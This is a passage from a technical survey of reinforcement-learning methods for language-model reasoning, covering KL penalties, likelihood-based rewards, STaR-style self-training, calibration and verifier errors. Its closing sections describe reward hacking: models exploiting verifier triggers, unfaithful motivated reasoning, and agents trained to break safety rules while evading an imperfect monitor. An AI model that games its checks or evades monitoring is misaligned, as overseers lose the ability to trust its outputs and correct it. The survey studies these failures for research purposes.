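| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
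| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On the training task, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same pass@16, and both scored lower than the starting model. The mass-covering versions did much better on Spider and mathematics, so their clearest benefit was preserving abilities that the training questions did not exercise.

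These runs differ in more than the direction of the KL. The reverse-KL run penalized the model on its own fresh traces for all questions, while the other two replayed stored traces and left the mastered questions out of reinforcement learning. A better-controlled comparison tested a family of divergences between the reverse and forward KL, all with stored traces. Pass@16 rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider between the setting nearest the reverse KL and the one nearest the forward KL. The direction seems to affect pass@16, but only by a few points.

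More replay preserves more coverage. Applying both reinforcement learning and the penalty to all 8,958 questions raised pass@16 to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but greedy accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

When the models were trained on mathematics problems instead, the results depended on the model. For Llama, GRPO lowered average pass@k from 55.1% to 51.8%, while the forward-KL version lowered it only to 54.4%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised the average from 65.4% to 67.7%, and the two mass-covering versions raised it to between 70% and 71%.

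### Forward KL without stored traces

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a forward-KL penalty and an entropy bonus to GRPO. The method, RAPO, also flattens the reference distribution by raising each probability to a power between 0 and 1, which depends on the reward, and rescaling the results. In one version, the power is 0.83 for a correct trace and 0.45 for a wrong one. Before rescaling, a token with a reference probability of 0.01 then gets a weight of 0.02 in a correct trace and 0.13 in a wrong one, so the penalty holds the model less closely to the original reference distribution after a wrong trace.

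They argue that the reverse KL confines a model to text that the reference model can write. Strictly, it rules out only text to which the reference model assigns a probability of exactly zero, and a language model almost never does that. The reverse KL penalizes a large increase in the probability of very rare text but doesn't forbid it.

The table shows pass@1024 in percent. RAPO-light uses the forward KL with an unchanged reference distribution.

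| Method | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.6 | 60.0 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 65.6 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| RAPO-light | 66.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| RAPO | 63.0 | 65.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |

Each of RAPO's two versions beat the reverse KL in three of four cases. The paper's headline gains are based on the better version's score in each column. Several scores are close to the 64% expected from random guessing, and each test has only about 30 problems.

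RAPO also solved some problems that the starting model had failed 2,048 times. One correct answer in 2,048 attempts gives such a problem a pass@1024 score of 0.5, so a few lucky guesses could produce much of this gain. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that RAPO's advantage shrinks when the model gets fewer attempts.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the opposite with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Without a baseline for the penalty, pass@16 averaged 52.4% over six mathematics tests with the reverse KL and 47.8% with the forward KL. They suggest that the forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics, but did not test this separately. With a baseline, the averages were closer, at 47.9% for the reverse KL and 46.4% for the forward KL. Results on AIME 2025 were especially unstable, with the forward KL leading by 7 points without the baseline and trailing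 by 9 with it.

These results probably differ from those in *The Choice of Divergence* partly because RAPO and the method of Yao and colleagues estimate the forward KL from traces that the model writes during training. Suppose a model has drifted until it writes trace B only 0.5% of the time. A group of eight fresh traces would then contain B about 4% of the time, so the penalty could rarely restore it. Eight stored correct traces from the original model would include B 83% of the time.

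Differentiating RAPO's estimate inside the loss, as GRPO does with its own penalty, does not give the forward-KL gradient. For the toy model with probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 and the original reference, the average gradient is 0.60 instead of 0.32.

Yao and colleagues' main experiments also show that a reverse-KL penalty can improve coverage. Their method penalizes each token for the divergence that builds up over the rest of the trace, whereas GRPO's usual penalty is computed for each token separately. The table gives average pass@16 in percent over the same six tests.

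| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO with its usual penalty | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO with the cumulative penalty | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

Training with the cumulative reverse-KL penalty outperformed training without a penalty at every size. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the reverse KL itself causes the loss of coverage.

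### Matching a distribution of rewards

Another approach, FlowRL, changes the target. As Li and colleagues describe it in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, it adapts GFlowNet training to language models. It learns a normalizing constant and trains the model towards a distribution in which each trace's probability grows exponentially with its reward. It still minimizes a reverse KL, but the target is spread out. In the toy question, a target based on reward alone weights A and B equally, while a forward KL towards the posterior would keep their four-to-one ratio. A reverse KL can therefore produce the more varied model in principle.

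Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, compares two probability distributions over each group of sampled traces. The target distribution weights each trace in proportion to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ a temperature. The model's distribution weights each trace in proportion to the exponential of its average log probability per token. DMPO adds the squared difference between the two distributions to the GRPO loss. This approximates a forward KL, but uses squared error to keep the gradients bounded.

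They tested it on combinatorial problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where many answers are valid but few are nearly optimal. The quality score compares a model's solution with a standard solver's. A route 25% longer than the solver's scores 80%, and an invalid route scores 0. The comparison includes the method from *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which uses pass@k as the reward.

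| Method | Valid solutions, visual problems (%) | Quality, visual problems (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7 | 38.4 | 42.5 |
| Pass@k training | 62.7 | 34.8 | – |
| FlowRL | 58.6 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| DMPO | 61.9 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

DMPO found better solutions than GRPO, and Li and colleagues infer that it explored more widely. However, a model can find better solutions without using more varied methods, and DMPO's output had lower entropy than GRPO's. FlowRL barely improved on GRPO on the visual problems and did worse in mathematics, though the developers of a competing method ran these experiments.

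DMPO's formula also does little to prevent collapse when traces are long. Suppose one correct trace of 1,000 tokens is 22,000 times as probable as another of the same length. Their average log probabilities differ by only 0.01 per token, so DMPO treats them as almost balanced, with shares of 50.25% and 49.75%. If a group contains two correct and two wrong traces with similar averages, the extra term pushes both correct traces up and both wrong ones down, much as GRPO does. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger or smoother reward signal.

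An ablation that might have separated these explanations is hard to interpret because its results for standard DMPO don't match the main results for the same problems. In that ablation, a version of DMPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 38.6% for quality, about the same as GRPO.

### Counting different solutions

Measuring diversity directly requires a rule for when two solutions count as different. For GSM8K, Yuan and colleagues counted distinct lists of equations. Wang and colleagues counted distinct correct paths in their network-planning experiment, where pass@k on the training pairs would not have revealed the collapse in diversity.

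*The Choice of Divergence* includes a similar count for a language model. The researchers built a model that solved SQL problems in five styles, then trained it with reinforcement learning and sampled 32 solutions per question. Before reinforcement learning, the model produced all five styles. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most outputs used a single style, while the forward-KL version kept considerably more of the five.

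This is the most direct evidence that a mass-covering penalty can preserve different ways of writing a solution. But *The Choice of Divergence* identifies each style by the output's opening words, and two solutions with different openings can still contain the same query.

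## What replaces the reward when answers cannot be checked?

For many questions, no program can check a new answer against the recorded one. For example, two correct proofs in ordinary language may each run to several paragraphs without sharing a sentence. Rejection sampling and GRPO need each attempt to be judged correct or incorrect, so they can't use such data. The hidden-variable approach needs only the probability of the recorded answer, which a language model can calculate for any text.

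The model first writes a trace from the question alone. One then appends the reference answer in place of the model's own and reads off its probability:

$$a(z) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Computing the answer probability $a(z)$ takes a single pass through the network. This probability replaces the yes-or-no check $c(z,y)$, and its average over traces is the marginal likelihood. Methods differ mainly in whether they reward $a(z)$ or its logarithm. *GeneralThinker* (2026), like CoVRL, uses the logarithm.

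### A bound that needs no second model

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, introduce JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), which aims at the log marginal likelihood. The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate without bias from a few samples, so they use Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside:

$$\log \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,a(z) \;\ge\; \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\log a(z).$$

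The right-hand side is an expected reward, with $\log a(z)$ as the reward. Unlike a verifier's score, this reward depends on $\theta$, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\Bigl[\log a(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\Bigr].$$

The term with $\log a(z)$ is a policy gradient on the trace. The other term is supervised learning on the reference answer, with the trace as context. JEPO also subtracts a leave-one-out baseline from the reward.

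The bound is the ELBO with $q$ set to $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, the model's distribution over traces when it isn't shown the answer. The KL penalty between $q$ and the model is then zero, which leaves only the log probability of the answer, averaged over traces sampled from the model. This avoids training a separate $q$, but the bound is exact only if the answer is equally likely after every trace.

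For example, suppose a model writes two traces equally often, and they give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The average probability is about 0.45, and its logarithm is −0.80. The average of the two logarithms, which is the bound, is −3.51. Suppose a second model ignores its trace and always gives the answer a probability of 0.1, so both quantities are −2.30. The first model has the higher expected probability, because its bad trace only about halves the reward, but the second has the higher bound.

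The multi-sample bound described earlier reduces this problem by averaging several traces inside the logarithm. The first model's bound rises to −2.15 with two traces and −1.21 with four, so it now beats the model that ignores its trace. In the supervised term, each trace now gets a weight of $a(z_i)/\sum_j a(z_j)$, so if a group contains one trace of each kind, the good one gets 99.9% of the weight.

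### JEPO on three kinds of mathematics

Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared it with reinforcement learning that used Sympy, a symbolic algebra program, to check answers.

On MATH, where Sympy can check nearly every answer, reinforcement learning scored higher than JEPO on the training questions. On the test questions, JEPO with four traces did about as well as reinforcement learning, and with the 70B model it scored slightly higher, at 70%.

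The second dataset, Numina, contained about 22,000 training questions. At least 40% had answers that Sympy could not check, such as an inequality that holds for every real number. When Sympy did the grading, reinforcement learning improved faster than JEPO. When a language model also reviewed the answers that Sympy had rejected, JEPO did better, especially on the uncheckable questions. Tang and colleagues also combined the two methods, using JEPO only when no attempt in a group earned a reward. The combination did well under both kinds of grading.

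At both model sizes, JEPO gave unseen reference proofs a higher likelihood than supervised training on reference proofs without traces did. Most of this improvement depended on JEPO's supervised term, and without it the likelihood stopped improving at a lower level. But on MATH, a small weight on the supervised term worked better, probably because a larger weight could let the model memorize short answers regardless of the trace.

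The proof experiment did not test whether the models could write valid proofs. A higher likelihood for a reference proof is only indirect evidence that they could.

### Rewarding the probability itself

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, reward $a(z)$ without the logarithm. Their method, VeriFree, has the gradient

$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,a(z)\Bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\Bigr].$$

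If only one string counts as correct, this is exactly the gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning on the pass rate, but with less noise. After a trace with $a(z) = 0.9$, a sampled answer would get a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always gives 0.9. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never increases the variance of the single-sample gradient.

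The VeriFree paper also objects to JEPO's supervised term. If a trace concludes that seven apples remain but the correct answer is six, JEPO with one trace still trains the model to write "6" after that reasoning, which teaches it to disregard what it has just written. VeriFree multiplies the same update by $a(z)$, which is close to zero here. The objection is much weaker for the multi-sample version of JEPO, which gives more weight to traces that support the answer. But those weights always sum to 1, so the model still trains on the answer with full weight even if every trace in a group is wrong.

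VeriFree did about as well as reinforcement learning with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, the 8B Qwen3 model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the verifier. The 1.7B model scored 46.9% and 47.0%, respectively. The training set contained only answers shorter than seven tokens, so these results don't show whether VeriFree can learn from long answers.

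### When the answer is long

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length. A 300-token proof with an average log probability of −1.18 per token has a probability of about $10^{-154}$. A trace that raises every token's log probability by 0.01 makes the proof 20 times as likely, but if the reward is the probability itself, it is still almost exactly zero. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the same trace raises it by 3.

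*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3B models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference answers, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. "Sampled" accuracy uses ordinary random sampling instead of greedy decoding.

| Training signal | MATH, greedy (%) | MATH, sampled (%) | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, trace length |
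|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Exact match | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 | – | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 | 2.77 | 5 |
| Supervised, no trace | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 | 2.77 | 5 |

On MATH, all the rewards gave similar greedy accuracy. The model trained with the log reward lost more than 12 points when it sampled its answers, because it keeps some probability on every plausible answer. This also explains its low perplexity, since perplexity rises sharply when a reference answer gets almost no probability.

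On proofs, the probability reward taught the model nothing, as the arithmetic predicts. The log reward matched supervised training but did not beat it.

Averaging over tokens is another way to keep the reward from shrinking toward zero on long answers. RLPR, a method from 2025, rewards the mean token probability. However, the mean can stay high even when the decisive token is unlikely. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and the decisive one has 0.01, the mean is 0.89, compared with 0.99 when all ten have a probability of 0.99. The product falls from 0.90 to 0.009.

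One can also divide the log probability by the answer's length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that this made little difference, whereas Tang and colleagues found that it stopped JEPO from working well on proofs. These findings are compatible because, with a single trace inside the logarithm, the division only changes how much each question counts. In the multi-sample bound, it also makes the traces' weights nearly equal, so good traces stand out less.

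### When the trace disappears

The last column of the table shows a more serious failure. Under the log reward, traces on proofs shrank from 226 tokens to 5. Those 5 tokens are just the formatting around an empty trace, so the method had become supervised training without reasoning.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues attributed the start of this collapse to the untrained model. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions and found that the reference answer tended to have a lower log probability after longer traces. Proofs that followed a long trace were unusual for the model, so reinforcement learning shortened the traces. On MATH, traces also shortened at first but then recovered, presumably because reasoning improves short answers enough to be worth keeping.

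The Jensen gap may contribute to the collapse, since a model that ignores its trace avoids the penalty for uneven traces. It cannot be the main cause, because traces also collapsed under the mean token probability, which involves no logarithm, and under JEPO with four traces. Another plausible explanation is that a proof already spells out its reasoning, leaving less for a separate trace to add.

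Several remedies kept the traces from shrinking but did not make them useful. A KL penalty and a penalty for short traces both lowered the likelihood of the reference answers. Training the model beforehand to write answers after its own traces kept the traces at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model only matched supervised training.

Tang and colleagues beat supervised training on proofs, with about ten times as much training, larger batches and a lower learning rate. Traces may therefore eventually become useful for long answers, but this would take much more compute than it does for short ones.

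### One wording among many

A reference answer is only one way to phrase a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". A model that tends to write "Quantum physics is not deterministic" is right, but may give "No" a low probability.

The format of a date can change the probability a model assigns to it. In a case study in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), a model that had just run two searches for a date assigned a mean log probability of −5.44 to "25 May 1965" and −3.09 to "May 25, 1965".

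If an awkwardly worded reference answer lowers the reward equally across all traces for a question, the baseline cancels the effect. The wording distorts training when some traces make it more likely than others do. If the reference answer is "no", a sound trace that ends in "not deterministic" can receive a lower reward than a careless one that ends in "no", so the model learns the dataset's phrasing along with reasoning.

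Zhou and colleagues tested a remedy by adding equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset, which helped only slightly. The benefit could be larger for prose, because mathematical answers have fewer equivalent forms.

Xiao and colleagues instead let the model write its own answer $\hat y$ and score it by how well the traces that support $\hat y$ also support the reference:

$$\rho(\hat y) = \frac{\sum_j \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, z_j)\,a(z_j)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, z_j)}.$$

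This estimates the average of $a(z)$ over the posterior given the model's own answer. Suppose one trace leads to "No" with probability 0.5, "not deterministic" with 0.4 and "Yes" with 0.1, while another leads to "Yes" with probability 0.9 and never to the other two. Then "No" and "not deterministic" both score 0.5, and "Yes" scores 0.05.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on six tests for Qwen3 base models trained with each reward, on either general or mathematical questions.

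| Reward | 4B, general | 8B, general | 4B, mathematics | 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Hand-written rules | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Conditional expectation | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The new reward did best on general questions, but the rules were marginally better on mathematics, perhaps because the new reward gives partial credit for wrong answers, which suits prose better than arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer was 14, but the wrong answer 13 earned 0.313 because traces that lead to 13 often make 14 likely too.

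VeriFree did worse here than in its original tests. On general questions it even scored below exact match, even though the two share an objective. Longer reference answers may explain this, since Xiao and colleagues do not mention limiting answer length.

Mean token probability handles differences in wording better, because one unexpected word lowers the average only a little. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that on general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for a rule-based one. RLPR's reward still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases. *DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a small bonus for answers that differ from the reference within a set limit. Over six reasoning tests, this raised RLPR's average from 50.0% to 51.3% on a Qwen model, but only from 38.1%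 to 38.2% on a Llama model.

### Thinking before the next word

Ordinary text can also supply the reference answers, as it did in the BoLT experiments. Quiet-STaR, a 2024 successor to STaR, trained a model to write short thoughts throughout a text and rewarded thoughts that made the following words more likely. An untrained model's thoughts tend to make its predictions worse, so Quiet-STaR used a learned weight to blend the predictions made with and without the thought.

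Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply a similar idea late in pretraining. At a chosen position in a document, the model writes several thoughts $z$ and then predicts the next token $y$ after each one. The reward is the thought's information gain,

$$r(z) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \log \bar\pi(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the preceding text and $\bar\pi$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. The reward is positive only when thinking helps. With one token as the answer, the probability rarely becomes vanishingly small. RLP has no supervised term and updates only the probabilities of the thoughts.

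The slowly changing copy $\bar\pi$ has no effect on the update in the algorithm published by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, although they argue that it helps to prevent reward hacking. All thoughts at one position share the same $\log \bar\pi(y \mid x)$, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. If two thoughts receive rewards of −0.2 and −0.6, both made the prediction worse, but training still reinforces the first. The remaining update is JEPO's policy-gradient term with a leave-one-out baseline and clipping.

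RLP's reported gains are large. It raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP kept its advantage when ordinary pretraining used 35 times as much data to match RLP's computation. After identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the RLP model scored 42.5% and the ordinary one 39.9%, so about half of the lead remained.

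On a 12B model, RLP raised the science average from 34.5% to 57.3%. Later training narrowed this gap to 5.6 points: the model averaged 64.5% with RLP and 58.9% without it. Much of the early gain may therefore come from learning to reason before answering, which the model also learns in later training.

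## Does a correct answer vouch for the reasoning behind it?

A correct answer is evidence of sound reasoning, but the evidence is weaker the more often unsound reasoning also leads to a correct answer. Both EM and outcome-reward reinforcement learning evaluate a trace only by its answer.

Suppose a model answers many different two-choice questions. With probability 0.2 it reasons soundly and is always right. With probability 0.8 it guesses, writes something plausible around the guess, and is right half the time. The pass rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 of the correct traces contain sound reasoning. An exact EM step fits the model to those correct traces, which raises the share of sound reasoning from 1/5 to 1/3. The next step raises it to 1/2.

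Each round multiplies the odds of sound to unsound reasoning by the ratio of their success rates, which is 2 here. The table starts with 20% sound reasoning and varies the success rates.

| Sound reasoning succeeds | Unsound method succeeds | Sound share after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 20% (five options) | 56% | 86% | 97% |
| always | 50% (two options) | 33% | 50% | 67% |
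| always | always | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | always | 18% | 17% | 15% |

EM never removes a flawed shortcut that always reaches the right answer. If careful reasoning sometimes slips, the shortcut even gains on it.

Policy gradients also favor sound reasoning over guessing, but they can do worse than EM when a shortcut always gives the correct answer. If a model uses the shortcut 60% of the time, reasons soundly 20% of the time and fails the remaining 20%, gradient ascent raises the shortcut's log-weight three times as fast as that of sound reasoning, because it favors the more common of two successful traces.

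The calculation also assumes that unsound reasoning continues to reach the right answer only by chance. A model that memorizes the training answers gets those questions right whatever reasoning it writes first. In the two-choice example, the share of sound reasoning would then stop at one third, and the model would answer every training question correctly but only two thirds of new ones.

These numbers fit what Zelikman and colleagues reported about STaR, including that two-choice questions yield many poor rationales. In the example above, guesses make up two thirds of the traces accepted in the first round when there are two options, 44% when there are five, and under 1% when there are a thousand possible answers. In the STaR arithmetic task, a wrong step almost always led to a wrong sum. On CommonsenseQA, simple cues such as similarity of meaning give about 30% accuracy without any reasoning.

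Filtering by answers still seemed to improve the reasoning there. Zelikman and colleagues showed crowdworkers traces for questions the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's trace higher. The test was small and measured how convincing the justifications were, not whether they were valid.

### A proof that wrong steps fade

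*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that under certain conditions wrong steps disappear from STaR's training data. In the paper's model, a trace has a fixed number of steps, and each step has the same number of possible outcomes, only one of which is correct.

The simplest case has two steps with two possible outcomes each. If the first step is wrong and the second is right, the answer is wrong. A wrong first step therefore survives the filter only if a second error cancels it. Let $a$ be the probability that a step is correct. Accepted traces have either two correct steps or two wrong ones, so after one round of training

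$$a_{\text{new}} = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}.$$

Starting from 0.6, this gives 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. The share of accepted traces that contain errors falls from 31% in the first round to 17%, 4% and 0.2% in the next three.

In the general case, the theory predicts that training improves the model only if the starting model beats chance at every step, or at every step but one.

The proof makes strong assumptions. Each question has one correct route, all wrong outcomes of a step are equally likely, training reproduces the frequencies in the accepted data exactly, and the loop uses no hints. Most importantly, each step the model writes depends only on the previous one (the Markov assumption).

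Chang and colleagues show that the result fails without the Markov assumption. If the second step can also read the question, the model can learn the right answer to each question in one round, regardless of the first step. The filter then accepts every trace, so the share with errors in the example stays at 31% in all later rounds. This is the memorization problem from the two-choice example.

They reply that real models rely mostly on a few recent steps, so they approximately satisfy the assumption. That may be true of long calculations. But an ordinary language model can always read the question, so it can choose its answer without using the trace. The approximation fails in those cases, which are the ones that matter here.

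Their experiments with GPT-2 and two other small models do not settle this. The share of wrong traces fell over the rounds, as predicted, but the researchers had limited each model's context to the previous step and allowed only valid outcomes. The CoT-Pass@K comparison provides evidence from an ordinary model. Reinforcement learning on answers alone also increased the number of AIME problems it solved with reasoning that a second model judged correct.

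### Justifying an answer and finding it

With hint-conditioned sampling, the model practices justifying an answer it has been given, which may differ from finding one. The answer can guide the reasoning in a calculation, because the model can work backwards from it and check each step, but on a question of judgment the model may be able to justify the answer without working through the question.

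One of STaR's example prompts asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The model reasons that "grocery cart makes the most sense" among the options, but the sentence would read equally well with "fruit basket" in place of "grocery cart". Zelikman and colleagues found a similar pattern in traces with correct answers, where the model states that the answer must have some property and that the chosen option has it, without explaining why.

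A model that learns this pattern can pick an answer first and write the argument afterwards. Its accuracy would then be no better than if it answered immediately. The trace would also be unfaithful, meaning it does not describe what determined the answer. The filter cannot detect either problem. Even a sound trace can be unfaithful, if it gives a valid argument for an answer the model had already chosen for another reason.

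There is good reason to doubt that reasoning models' written traces are faithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that a trace can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that optimizing a reward can favor motivated reasoning even when the reward does not directly evaluate the reasoning. If that is right, unfaithful traces can arise even when the prompt contains no hints.

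Neither result shows how much hinted training adds. To measure that, one could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with hinted traces and one with unhinted traces, then edit a step in the middle of the traces each copy generates and count how often the answer changes. If hinted training teaches justification, the copy trained on hinted traces should change its answer less often.

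The concern is strongest for methods that give the model a hint on every question, such as prompt posterior sampling. That method produced the most accurate judges in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but we can't tell from accuracy whether a judge's stated reasons produced its scores. Methods that learn a posterior over traces carry a related risk that the answer will leak into the trace.

### Confidence after self-training

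Training only on successes might also make a model overconfident. The posterior conditions on a correct answer, so the training data contains none of the model's wrong answers. *EpiCaR* argues that this leaves the model unable to recognize its own mistakes.

The paper tested this with three rounds of STaR on MATH. To measure confidence, the researchers asked each model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last column shows the paper's own method, which also trains the model to label its attempts as right or wrong.

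| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after STaR (%) | Calibration error before | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 | 13.5 | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 | 38.2 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 | 43.2 | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
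| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 | 49.5 | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

STaR made calibration much worse in only one of the six models. This result is weaker than the paper's general claim that such training substantially worsens calibration. However, STaR barely changed the accuracy of the Llama models, so they are a poor test of what successful self-training does.

Even for Qwen-3-4B, confidence became more informative after STaR. The probability that the model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.68 to 0.77. But the confidence scores were on the wrong scale. Rescaling them reduced the error after STaR from 0.273 to 0.154, which is still above the 0.093 before STaR.

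Training on failures as well lowered the calibration error of four models compared with STaR, but raised it for the two smallest.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the answer check is perfect. Real verifiers accept some wrong answers (false positives) and reject some correct ones (false negatives). *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, points out that a correct answer from flawed reasoning is also a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning.

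Let $\rho_+$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho_-$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If these errors are random, the observed pass rate is

$$\tilde p = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\tilde p = (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

Random errors in the reward shrink the average gradient but do not change its direction, as long as the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

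Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. When a verifier for arithmetic problems accepted any response containing "python", accuracy after training was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A similar trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The odds rule explains the difference. A trigger that always works gets every response accepted, whereas one that works half the time gets responses accepted less often than a method that usually finds the right answer.

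Natural verifiers have such weaknesses too. One language-model judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained against it consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Rule-based checkers mostly make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers.

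The same incentive exists when the verifier monitors conduct. Baum analyzes agents that are rewarded for completing a task and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose an agent completes the task 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time by breaking them, and the penalty for getting caught is as large as the reward for completing the task. Breaking the rules then has a higher expected return whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50%. Training that makes the agent better at evading the monitor can therefore make it less safe.

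Exploitation need not increase as models improve. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Why false positives matter most on hard questions

A false-positive rate of 1% is harmless on easy questions but not on hard ones, where there are few true successes to outweigh the false ones. The table assumes random errors and no false negatives. The last two columns show the weight on $\nabla_\theta\, p$ when training maximizes the log of the pass rate.

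| True pass rate | Accepted attempts that are wrong | Weight with a perfect verifier | Weight with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 8% | 10 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 1,000 | 90 |

Accepted wrong attempts matter more when training divides by the pass rate. Plain reinforcement learning gives them a total weight of 0.005 on a question with a 50% pass rate and 0.01 on one with a 0.1% pass rate, so they have little influence on either. Maximum likelihood gives each question's accepted attempts a total weight of 1, of which the wrong ones get 0.01 on the first question and 0.91 on the second.

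Random errors mostly cancel on average, but they add noise and cap the weight of hard questions at $1/\rho_+$. The $1/p$ weighting then loses much of its purpose. Errors that share a trigger do not cancel. Suppose 1% of attempts contain a trigger that always gets them accepted. On a question with a true pass rate of 1%, half of the accepted attempts train the model to use the trigger. Since all questions share the same parameters, the model may use it on easier questions too.

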